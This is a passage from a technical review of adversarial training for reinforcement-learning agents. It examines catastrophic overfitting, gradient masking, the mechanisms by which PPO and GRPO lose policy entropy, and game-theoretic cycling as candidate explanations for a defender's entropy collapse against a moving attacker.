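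The shortcut can occur even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Ahmed's policy network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 channels, so its size would not prevent the shortcut.

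*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training doesn't correct the failure. Pan saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then evaluated weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. Since the loss hardly changes in that direction, its gradient does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

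Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. He added this rule to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the rule, and none of four did with it. The sample is small, and the rule did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts as well. The attacks were always computed on the network being trained, so he prevented the collapse without freezing the attacker.

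*SORA* (2026) surveys other methods for preventing catastrophic overfitting, which add noise to the attack or adapt its step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the norm that limits the FGSM step. It reports no collapse in any configuration tested, with 1.02 times the computation of ordinary FGSM training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that an early symptom of collapse is a few attacks that lower the loss instead of raising it, and penalises the network for producing them.

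### When a moving source trains well

Changes in the network being attacked are not enough to ruin training. One-step and multi-step training both compute fresh attacks on the current defender for every batch, but in five CIFAR-10 runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, one-step FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while ten-step PGD training ended with 50.5%. Only the quality of the attack differed between the two methods.

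Mądry and colleagues had already found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily when they trained against multi-step PGD. Their classifier for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. They explain this success with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if an attack truly maximises the loss, the gradient at the attacked input can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. With a weak attack, training may reduce the loss at the point the attack found while raising it elsewhere in the box. The theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maxima, neither of which deep networks provide, so it gives a reason to expect success but does not prove it.

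Multi-step training also tends to straighten the loss surface, which is the opposite of what masking does. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found this effect in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, and simple attacks then work about as well as complex ones. But two-step PGD training also collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, though at larger budgets than FGSM training, and *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that multi-step training still suffers from degenerate minima.

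There is less evidence on agents. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, retrained an agent for the video game Pong while perturbing every frame with FGSM, apparently computed on the agent itself. The agent became resistant to FGSM, even at budgets other than the one used in training. But when they mapped its chosen action across small changes to a frame, the map was more fragmented than before retraining, as one would expect from a loss surface with sharp bends. They did not try a multi-step attack on the retrained agent or report its entropy, so their result is consistent with either kind of minimum.

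### Does a deterministic policy blunt the attack?

None of these experiments on classifiers measured the entropy of the defender's outputs. Whether low entropy could serve as the shortcut is easiest to see in a policy simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a policy has two actions and the difference between their scores, the logit margin, is a linear function of the input:

$$m = w\cdot x + b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

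p is the probability of the correct action. The worst change within budget ε lowers the margin by $r=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. FGSM finds that change exactly. If training multiplies w and b by c, the margin under attack becomes $c(m-r)$. The table starts from a clean margin of 2 and uses $-\ln p$ as the loss.

| Removed from the original margin | Weights | Margin under attack | Loss under attack | Entropy under attack |
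|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Original | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 nats |
| 0.5 | Doubled | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.19 nats |
| 2.5 | Original | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.66 nats |
| 2.5 | Doubled | −1.0 | 1.31 | 0.58 nats |
| 2.5 | Halved | −0.25 | 0.83 | 0.69 nats |

When the policy still prefers the correct action under attack, larger weights lower the loss and the policy moves toward determinism. When the attack reverses that preference, larger weights make the policy more confident in the wrong action, so training shrinks the weights and entropy rises toward its maximum of 0.69 nats.

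In the first case, the policy can reduce its loss by scaling up its weights. This makes it more certain but no more robust, because the attack flips its choice whenever r exceeds m, and the factor c cancels out of that comparison. Freezing the source would not remove this incentive. FGSM uses only the signs of the weights, which doubling does not change, so a frozen copy and the current policy produce the same perturbation. If the weights later change direction, the frozen attack removes at most as much margin as the white-box attack does. The correct action then survives in more situations, and in each of them sharpening the policy reduces the loss. In this model, a frozen source therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to become deterministic than a moving one does, which is the opposite of what Ahmed observed. PPO works with noisy estimates of which actions were good instead of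 known correct answers, so the model does not refute him, but it removes the simplest explanation.

Near-certainty in the policy does not stop the attack either. For the two-action policy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-p)\,w$. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks but its signs stay the same, so FGSM still moves every component by the full budget. The same holds for the sign-based PGD that Ahmed uses. With more than two actions, the gradient's direction can shift as the policy sharpens, but it shifts toward favouring the runner-up action, which is a sensible target. The attack fails only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In single-precision arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, where the entropy is less than a millionth of a nat. A two-action policy with an entropy of 0.2 nats has a margin of about 2.9. An average of 0.2 nats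 can include some situations with much larger margins, but saturation is unlikely to explain the collapse as a whole.

Pan suggests that inflated margins could link confidence to masking by creating a flat region of the loss where attacks with few steps stall. His own training protocol makes this explanation awkward, because it uses label smoothing of 0.4. Under the usual definition, this trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 64% and each of the other nine 4%, a target distribution with an entropy of about 1.4 nats. Raising the margin above 2.8 then increases the loss. Plain FGSM training still collapsed, so gradient masking can arise even when the training loss penalizes high confidence.

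A policy can still escape an attack by ignoring its input, like the constant policy in Zhang and colleagues' counterexample. In the linear model, this means a w of zero and a large b, which also brings entropy close to zero. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to one class, although they could learn to classify well from clean images. This is the closest parallel in image classification to Ahmed's deterministic policy, and it occurred with attacks computed on the network being trained. The entropy differs, however, because a classifier that ignores its input minimises its loss by predicting how often each class occurs, which gives an entropy of 2.30 nats with ten equally common classes. A policy maximises reward, so if it ignores its input, it does best by putting all its probability on the action that earns most on average.

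An agent that always moves in the same direction would rarely reach its goal in Ahmed's grids. The collapsed policies' success rate, which is missing, would therefore show whether they had stopped using their observations or had only become overconfident.

### Warning signs in Ahmed's attack results

Masked gradients make weak attacks fail, so a high score under attack needs checking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. They judged that adversarial training with PGD does not depend on masked gradients. They also listed five symptoms of the problem, which can be compared with what Ahmed reports.

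| Symptom of gradient masking | Ahmed's results |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | The undefended policy keeps 2.5% success under FGSM but 72.5% under PGD at the same budget |
| Transfer attacks beat white-box attacks | No transfer attacks in the final test |
| Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail | Not reported |
| Random search finds failures that gradient attacks miss | Random noise in some settings, but no search for the worst noise |
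| A larger budget does no more damage | Possible: the worst setting has a budget of 0.20, although PGD tests go up to 0.30 |

The first row shows far more agents reaching their goals under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD can reach every perturbation that FGSM can. Ahmed ran PGD from five random starting points at a budget of 0.20, and 87 of 120 agents still reached their goals. By his account, only three did under FGSM. Adversarial training cannot have masked the gradients here, because the undefended policy never trained on attacks.

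Ahmed's introduction attributes the 2.5% to a single gradient step (FGSM), but the figure is the minimum over 21 settings, and he gives no table of the individual scores, so it may come from another setting. Three of the settings drop entire channels of the observation. Dropping the channel with the goal hint removes the information about where to go, so a score near zero would be unsurprising for any policy that relied on that hint.

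If the attribution is right, the difference may lie in how the attacks play out over an episode. FGSM is deterministic, so an agent that waits or bumps into a wall may see the same window again, receive the same perturbation and repeat the same mistake until its 64 steps run out. PGD starts from a random point each time, so the agent may make a different mistake at the next step and get moving again. An attack can therefore be better at raising the loss at each step but worse at stopping the agent. The symptoms that Athalye and colleagues list don't account for this because they were meant for classifiers, where each input counts separately.

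The five-restart test is also weaker than its name suggests. Usually, the attacker restarts on each input and keeps the most harmful perturbation. Ahmed instead takes the lowest success rate over five repetitions, so no single step faces the worst of five attacks. The defended policy also shows a smaller version of the same anomaly. Adv-PPO's success rate is 68.3% under five-restart PGD at a budget of 0.30 but only 59.2% in its worst setting, so something other than PGD at the tested budgets probably hurt it most.

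How much Adv-PPO improves on the undefended policy depends on what explains the 2.5% result. The gain is 57 points in the worst setting. Under five-restart PGD, success rises from 72.5% to 79.2% at a budget of 0.20, a difference of eight agents in 120, and from 42.5% to 68.3% at 0.30. If one-step FGSM is the stronger attack, the PGD figures overstate the robustness of every policy. If the 2.5% comes from a missing channel, the PGD figures are the better measure of robustness to gradient attacks, and the gain is real but much smaller than 57 points.

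A few simple checks would narrow this down. Ahmed could publish the 21 scores, count how often each attack changes the chosen action, and keep the more harmful of the FGSM and PGD perturbations at every step. He could also raise the budget to 0.5, so that the attacker can make all observations identical by setting every entry to 0.5. Any policy should then fail, and an attack that left many agents successful would clearly be defective. Passing these checks would not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five symptoms do not cover every case of masking.

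The anomaly also affects training, because the undefended policy is the frozen network on which the training attacks are computed. If PGD works poorly on that network, some of the training attacks were weaker than their budget implies, and the defender that kept its entropy may have faced an attacker that was weaker as well as frozen. Ahmed does not say what share of the training attacks use PGD.

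## How policy-gradient training loses entropy

Policy entropy falls during reinforcement learning even without an attacker. The clearest measurements come from language models that learn to solve mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check each answer. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used eleven models from four families and three learning algorithms, and saw entropy drop sharply early in training whenever they did nothing to prevent it. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual improvement.

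Entropy falls in whichever policy is learning, attacker or defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a prompt-writing attacker, its entropy fell too. Some of the entropy loss Ahmed saw in his defender may therefore have been unrelated to the source of the attacks.

### The covariance formula

A softmax policy computes a score $z_a$, or logit, for each action and turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of the entropy H with respect to one score is $-\pi(a)\,(\ln\pi(a)+H)$. Since −H is the average of ln π, adding up the effects of small changes $\Delta z_a$ gives a covariance:

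$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the scores of actions that are already likely. The size of each change depends on the learning rule. A natural-gradient step measures its length by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than its weights. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that such a step, of size η, adds η times the advantage to each score if the policy stores a separate score for every action in every situation. Substituting this gives the result of Cui and colleagues:

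$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

An ordinary gradient step also multiplies each change by the action's probability, because the policy samples likely actions more often. *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the corresponding formula:

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\,\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a policy takes the right action with a probability of 0.6 and each of four wrong ones with a probability of 0.1. Let the advantages be +1 for the right action and −1.5 for the others, so that they average zero under the policy. The natural-gradient covariance is then

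$$0.6\ln 0.6\times 1+0.4\ln 0.1\times(-1.5)\approx+1.08$$

For η = 0.1, the formula gives an entropy drop of 0.108 nats from the starting value of 1.23, and computing the new probabilities directly gives a drop of 0.112. If the rewards stay the same, twelve such steps bring entropy below 0.2 nats. With the ordinary gradient, the covariance is +0.32, so entropy falls more slowly.

The covariance turns negative, and entropy rises, when an unlikely action does well or a likely one does badly. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, the covariance stayed mostly positive, and the measured changes in entropy matched it. A positive covariance makes sense for a model that has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning, since its likely answers are often right.

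The simple formulas treat every situation separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derived a version for networks that includes the overlap between the gradients of different actions, because an update meant for one action also changes the others.

### What PPO's clipping does to entropy

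Clipping slows the loss of entropy. Petrenko and colleagues state that if every action's probability ratio stays within the clip range, one iteration can remove at most a fraction $\epsilon_c$ of the entropy in a situation. With Ahmed's clip width of 0.2, entropy needs at least ten iterations to fall from 1.61 nats to below 0.2, or at least four if it starts at 0.4. He reported a collapse within "a few" iterations, so either his early runs began with low entropy or some ratios left the clip range, which PPO discourages but does not prevent.

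Clipping also affects rare and common actions differently. An action with a probability of 90% can grow by at most 11%, so it never reaches the upper limit of 20%. An action at 1% reaches that limit when its probability rises to 1.2%, and PPO then discards further updates from the same batch that would increase it. The upper limit therefore mostly blocks updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mostly preserves entropy by stopping PPO from suppressing rare actions further.

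Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated these two effects by analysing random rewards, for which the covariance term averages zero. Clipping can still change entropy even though there is nothing to learn. They show that the direction of the change depends on the shape of the policy, and that the directions in the title hold for language models because a few tokens usually have most of the probability. A policy that already solves most of Ahmed's grids probably has similarly concentrated probabilities on clean inputs, but an attack can change this.

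Rounding can also contribute to entropy loss. Language models often train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds log-probabilities coarsely. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding inflates the probability ratio on average, so the ratio for promising rare actions reaches its upper limit too early. When they corrected the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose in one setting where it had previously collapsed.

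### Settings that speed up the collapse

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested which training settings affect entropy in a seven-billion-parameter language model. The experiments used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but doesn't need a separate estimate of V.

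When He and colleagues took one gradient step on each batch of fresh answers, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept rising. With two or four steps, entropy fell to very small values within a few training steps, and test scores no longer improved consistently. This happened whether they split each batch into smaller ones or reused the whole batch. Entropy did not collapse in runs with equally small batches but only one step per batch, so the likely cause is training on answers from an outdated policy, not the noise of small batches.

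Collecting more data did not help preserve entropy. With one step per batch, changing the number of problems or answers per problem made little difference to entropy. With four steps, entropy collapsed at least as fast when the batch was four times as large.

Petrenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks in simulated apps. GRPO, which went through each batch twice, lost nearly 90% of its entropy. The RLOO algorithm, which took one step on each fresh batch, lost considerably less. It still lost some, as the covariance formula predicts when likely actions are also good ones.

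Ahmed takes 16 gradient steps per batch, four times the largest number that He and colleagues tested. Ahmed's network is tiny and chooses among only five actions, so their results may not carry over to it. His frozen-source recipe also takes 16 steps, so the number of steps cannot by itself explain a difference between frozen and moving sources. But taking that many steps could make any other pressure toward determinism act much faster.

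### Remedies that leave the data source alone

The usual remedy, an entropy bonus, is hard to tune. In one test by He and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.0001 did not stop the collapse, while every value from 0.0005 to 0.01 eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model. At 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. He and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient during training. Other groups changed the clip or the advantages instead.

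| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive entropy bonus (He and colleagues) | Raises the coefficient when entropy is below a target of 0.2 and lowers it when entropy is above | Prevented collapse with four steps per batch, but entropy remained unstable |
| Higher upper clip limit (He and colleagues) | Lets probabilities grow by 25% or 26.5% instead of 20% | Slower loss of entropy and better test scores; at 28%, entropy rose sharply |
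| ADAPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Moves the upper limit between 20% and 32% to keep entropy near its initial value | Steady entropy and better scores than a fixed limit of 28% |
| REPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Lowers the advantages of likely actions and raises those of unlikely ones | Steady entropy and better scores than GRPO |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov (Cui and colleagues) | Cancels or penalises updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance | Higher entropy and better scores than GRPO |

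KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in a training library. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Clip-Cov held entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64 in a run on tasks requiring several actions, after other fixes had failed.

Controlling entropy does not guarantee stable training. In one run using Clip-Cov in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), accuracy on math problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had started writing until it reached the length limit, and it almost never gave a final answer in the required format. Because nearly all attempts failed, comparing them gave the model little to learn from.

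None of these remedies changes the training problems, so Ahmed could have combined any of them with a moving attack source. If that had worked, it would have shown that freezing the source was unnecessary.

### When low entropy is a problem

A policy learns only from the actions it tries. At an entropy of 0.2 nats in a five-action grid, each of the four less likely moves has a probability of about 0.9% if they share the remainder evenly. The policy would then take a detour that needs three particular moves of this kind about once in 1.5 million attempts, compared with once in 125 for a policy that chooses at random. If the detour is the best route, the policy may never discover it. GRPO also gets no learning signal from a question when all the answers earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

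Petrenko and colleagues tested how losing entropy affects later learning by training models on one task and then on another. Models that had lost entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second task, while models trained with REPO kept exploring and did better. They also found that accuracy depended more on entropy throughout training than on its final value. Runs that differed only in the last steps had similar scores.

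A fall in entropy can also be a sign of success. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between test score R and entropy with

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b are constants for a given model and data. As H falls to zero, R rises toward its ceiling of b − a. On this account the model buys performance with entropy and can improve no further once the entropy has gone. But the formula describes runs without entropy control, and it isn't a general law. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its larger model still solved 71.0% of one set of mathematics problems, not far below the best result of 77.2%.

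In a fully observed task with a fixed environment, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so training should eventually remove most of the entropy. Each agent in Ahmed's task sees only part of the grid, but one move is still often clearly best. Suppose the best move is worth 0.05 more than each of the other four, which is about the return an agent loses by wasting one step next to the goal with his discount factor of 0.95. With an entropy bonus of 0.01, and leaving out the regularizers, the objective is greatest when $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/0.01}$. The best move then has a probability of 97.4%, and entropy is 0.16 nats.

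That is below the level Ahmed treats as a collapse, although the policy is behaving exactly as the objective asks. Situations with two equally good moves would have higher entropy, so the average over a whole grid could be well above 0.16. Even so, a reading below 0.2 nats could come from a solved task. (He and colleagues use the same number, 0.2, as a healthy target, because most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict.)

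### What attacked inputs change

An attack can reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose it raises one wrong action to a probability of 0.6 and leaves the right action at 0.1, with the other three also at 0.1. Let the advantages be +4.5 for the right action and −0.5 for the rest, which again average zero. The covariance is now

$$0.1\ln0.1\times4.5+\big(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.1\big)\times(-0.5)\approx-0.54$$

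Entropy therefore rises at first, because training moves probability from the most likely action to a rare one. The covariance under the ordinary gradient is −0.16, so entropy initially rises there too. If natural-gradient steps continue with the same rewards, entropy peaks at 1.32 nats, when the right action reaches 27% probability. Entropy falls below its starting value once the right action passes about 46%, and from then on the policy sharpens as it would on clean inputs.

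The covariance formula and the two-action linear model thus both imply that the defender should keep its entropy for longer against a co-evolving attacker, which is harder to overcome, than against a frozen one.

The rise in entropy on attacked inputs may still be too small to offset the fall on clean ones. Weighting the two examples by Ahmed's 30% share of attacked inputs gives 0.7 × 1.08 − 0.3 × 0.54, or about +0.59, so average entropy would fall even if every attack succeeded. The attacked example also assumes a reward gap between right and wrong actions twice as large as the clean one does, which exaggerates the rise.

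Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention*, use attacks to increase randomness. They train a model that answers questions about images, and perturb the images in the direction that makes its next tokens less predictable. The model learns from its answers to both clean and perturbed images, and its answers to the perturbed images were more varied. The gradients for the attack come from the current policy, so the attack source changes with the model. This shows that a changing source doesn't always destroy entropy. It doesn't refute Ahmed, because his attack is designed to cause a wrong action and theirs to cause uncertainty.

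### Candidate causes of Ahmed's collapse

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for Ahmed's explanation. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots against the strongest adversary they could find for the current policy, and compared them with robots trained normally. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, adversarial training raised the return under the worst attack from −213 to 1,079 but cut the return without an attack from 5,048 to 1,412. They attribute the loss to the adversary, which creates poor solutions that small policy changes cannot escape. Moderating the adversary's strength gave better returns both with and without attacks.

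These results make it plausible that a moving attacker can trap a defender in a bad policy. But a low return does not imply low entropy. The adversary was also both very strong and moving, so the experiment is no better than Ahmed's runs at separating the effects of strength and movement.

**A weak entropy bonus** cannot start a collapse, but it does little to prevent one. In a natural-gradient step, a bonus with coefficient $c_2$ adds $\eta\,c_2\operatorname{Var}(\ln\pi)$ to the change in entropy. In the clean example, where the variance is 0.77, the bonus offsets less than 1% of the entropy loss at Ahmed's coefficient of 0.01 and about 4% at 0.05. Advantages usually shrink as a policy improves, which makes the bonus relatively stronger, but many PPO implementations rescale advantages to a standard size and so cancel this effect. Ahmed does not say whether his does.

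**Advantages from clean rollouts.** Ahmed's agents choose their actions on clean observations, and PPO then uses the resulting advantages to update the policy at attacked inputs. If the advantages are exact, the policy gets the same push at the attacked input as at the clean one. In the examples above, this push raises entropy at first, with a covariance of −0.08 under the ordinary gradient.

Estimated advantages contain errors, however. When the action comes from the same probabilities that PPO updates, an error that is equal for all actions in a situation cancels out on average. At an attacked input it doesn't cancel. If c is the error, $\pi$ the clean distribution and $\tilde\pi$ the attacked one, what remains is

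$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,c\,\big(\pi(a)-\tilde\pi(a)\big)$$

When c is positive, the policy learns to copy its clean choice, which may already be nearly deterministic. When c is negative, it moves away from its clean choice and becomes more certain of the wrong action that the attack favours. The effect grows with the distance between the two distributions, so a strong white-box attack would amplify it more than a weak transfer attack. This could explain why a moving source did more harm than a frozen one even if the movement itself was harmless, but nobody has tested that explanation.

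**Regularizers that a constant policy satisfies.** Both of Ahmed's consistency penalties are zero for a policy that ignores its observations, and the reward then pushes that policy toward a single action. A policy that still uses its observations can also lower the penalties by becoming more certain. Suppose there are two actions and an attack cuts the difference between their scores from 2 to 1.5. The divergence between the clean and attacked distributions is 0.015 nats. Multiplying both differences by four, to 8 and 6, makes the policy more certain and reduces the divergence to 0.0015 nats. Ahmed's certified-radius hinge is an example of a penalty that can collapse entropy even when the source is frozen.

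Each of these explanations suggests a different change to a run with a moving source, and that change should prevent the collapse if the explanation is right.

| Candidate cause | Also present with a frozen source? | Change to the moving-source run |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker that follows the defender | No | Take the source networks from a recording of another run |
| Weak entropy bonus | Yes | Adjust the coefficient to hold entropy at a target |
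| Advantages from clean rollouts | Yes | Show agents the attacked observations while they act |
| Consistency penalties | Yes | Set both weights to zero |
| Many gradient steps per batch | Yes | Take one step per batch |

In the recorded-source run, the attacker would still change over time but could not respond to the defender. Its attacks would probably transfer less well, so the trainer would have to raise the attack budget until they fooled the defender as often as before. Otherwise, the run would again confound the effect of the attacker's changes with the effect of its strength.

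The most informative experiment is a pair of runs from the same baseline, with the same random seeds and settings. One copies the defender's weights into the source network at every iteration, and the other keeps the source frozen. Both record the success rate, and entropy separately for clean and attacked inputs. They should also record how much each term of the loss contributes to the change in entropy, which is approximately the product of that term's gradient and the gradient of entropy. (Ahmed's optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients, so the contributions would need the same rescaling.)

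If entropy falls equally in both runs, the moving source is not the cause. If it falls only with the moving source, the recorded contributions show whether the loss came from PPO updates on clean inputs, PPO updates on attacked inputs or the penalties. The frozen run is essential because Ahmed's successful frozen-source defender may itself have ended with entropy below 0.2 nats.

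## What game theory predicts when both sides adapt

Ahmed explains the collapse by arguing that a defender keeps moving away from an attacker that follows it, and can settle only on a deterministic policy. Game theorists have exact results about this kind of interaction, mostly for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The results support him in part, because simple learning rules do drive players toward choosing one action with near certainty. But the action they favor keeps changing, and in the simplest example it is a frozen attacker that makes the defender permanently deterministic.

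### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The attacker wins a point if the choices match, and the defender wins one if they differ. Let p be the defender's probability of heads and q the attacker's. With x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, the attacker's expected gain per round is

$$f(x,y)=xy$$

The defender adjusts x to make this small, and the attacker adjusts y to make it large.

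A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The only one here is x = y = 0, where both players toss a fair coin. A defender with any other policy loses |x| points per round to an attacker that plays the best response, which is the policy that does best against that defender. A defender that plays heads 95% of the time has an entropy of 0.2 nats, the level at which Ahmed reports a collapse, and loses 0.9 points per round. Deterministic play isn't stable either, because the losing player can win by switching, so Ahmed's claim fails here too.

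Learning may still miss the equilibrium. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,x_t$$

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $1.01^{250}$, or about 12, in 500 steps, while the players circle it about eight times. Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not stop it. If the players take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's latest x, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero.

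At this step size, the spiral is too slow to explain a collapse within a few iterations. Fifty steps, roughly the number of updates in three of Ahmed's iterations, increase the distance by only 28%. With η = 0.5, the same fifty steps would multiply it by about 265. Step sizes in this game don't translate directly to a neural network, so the comparison only shows that a fast collapse would need large steps.

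Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD also compute a new attack from scratch each time instead of learning in small steps, so they are closer to playing a best response. The table shows how different attackers affect a defender that starts at 52.5% heads and takes gradient steps of 0.1.

| Attacker | Defender's probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Best response, recomputed at every step | Alternates between 52.5% and 47.5% |
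| Best response, recomputed every 20 steps | Swings between 0% and 100% |
| Starts at 50% heads and takes gradient steps of 0.1 | Spirals outward and nears 0% or 100% after about 600 steps |
| Best response to the starting policy, then frozen | Falls to 0% in 11 steps and stays there |

The defender stays almost perfectly random against the attacker that follows it most closely. Delay causes the large swings, because the defender overshoots while the attacker stays fixed. Ahmed's runs could resemble either of the first two rows, depending on how often he updated the source. If delay caused the collapse in his runs, updating the source more often should have prevented it.

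### Why learning rules push play to the boundary

The gradient steps above change the probabilities directly, whereas training a neural policy changes its logits. The natural-gradient step for a softmax policy is what game theorists call multiplicative weights. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta u_a}$, where $u_a$ is the expected payoff of that action, and rescales the results to sum to one.

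Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, studied games with an interior equilibrium, which gives every action some probability. They showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the players' current policies does not fall, and that the players move away from the equilibrium toward the boundary, where at least one action has zero probability. The result also covers decreasing step sizes, a wider family of learning rules and networks of more than two players.

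PPO learns from sampled actions rather than from exact payoffs, but sampling does not remove the problem. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves a similar result for players that learn from sampled play. Once they leave any region that stays away from the boundary, their expected time to return is infinite.

With infinitely small steps, the spiral becomes a closed loop. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved this for a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. If the game has an interior equilibrium, then from almost every starting point the players come back arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often. They prove it by finding a quantity that learning never changes. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, that quantity amounts to

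$$D=-\tfrac12\ln\big[4p(1-p)\big]-\tfrac12\ln\big[4q(1-q)\big]$$

D is zero at the equilibrium and infinite at the boundary. On the loop with D = 0.83, the defender reaches 95% heads when the attacker is at 50%. A quarter of a cycle later, the defender is back at 50% and the attacker almost always plays the same side. The defender's entropy therefore swings between 0.20 and 0.69 nats.

Finite steps make D grow, so each loop is wider than the last. The defender spends more of each cycle almost certain to play heads or almost certain to play tails, and less of it switching between them. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) likewise describes play that converges to the boundary and keeps fluctuating there. Someone logging only the defender's entropy would see low values most of the time and might conclude that the policy had settled.

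Ahmed could have distinguished the two cases by recording the defender's preferred action on a fixed set of observations. In a chase, those preferences should flip back and forth. A degenerate policy that always takes the same action would show no flips.

His agents have five actions, and play is already at the boundary when one of them has zero probability. The other four can still have up to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of entropy, so the theorems don't imply a fall below 0.2 nats. But an ordinary policy gradient moves slowly near certainty. With two actions, its effect on the logits is proportional to p(1 − p), so a defender at 99% changes its logits about 25 times more slowly than one at 50%. It also rarely samples the other action. A near-deterministic policy could therefore look stable for a few iterations even though the defender has an incentive to change it.

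Mertikopoulos and colleagues found one case where the players do settle on a pair of deterministic strategies, namely when that pair is the game's only equilibrium. Ahmed's claim would hold in such a game, but because of the payoffs rather than because the two sides keep adapting to each other.

In continuous time, each player's average policy approaches the equilibrium even while its current policy cycles. A defender that picked one of its past versions at random before each round would therefore play almost as if it were flipping a fair coin. But keeping many versions of a neural network takes a lot of storage, and averaging their weights into one network is not the same as averaging their policies.

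### Best responses to a frozen opponent

Against a fixed opponent, a player's expected payoff is the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by how often it chooses each action. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so some deterministic choice is always a best response. Randomness helps in matching pennies only because an opponent that adapts can exploit a predictable player, and a frozen opponent does not adapt.

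The same holds in fully observed games that last many steps, where a fixed opponent is part of the environment. Freezing the attacker therefore removes the defender's strategic reason to randomise. If Ahmed's defender kept its entropy against a frozen source, there must be another cause, such as the entropy bonus or incomplete learning.

The resulting policy can also be fragile. Training against the frozen attacker in the table produces a defender that always plays tails, which wins every round in training but loses every round to an attacker that adapts. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* that in larger games, too, retraining a defender against one strong attacker can make it weaker against others.

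### When the attacker controls only what the defender sees

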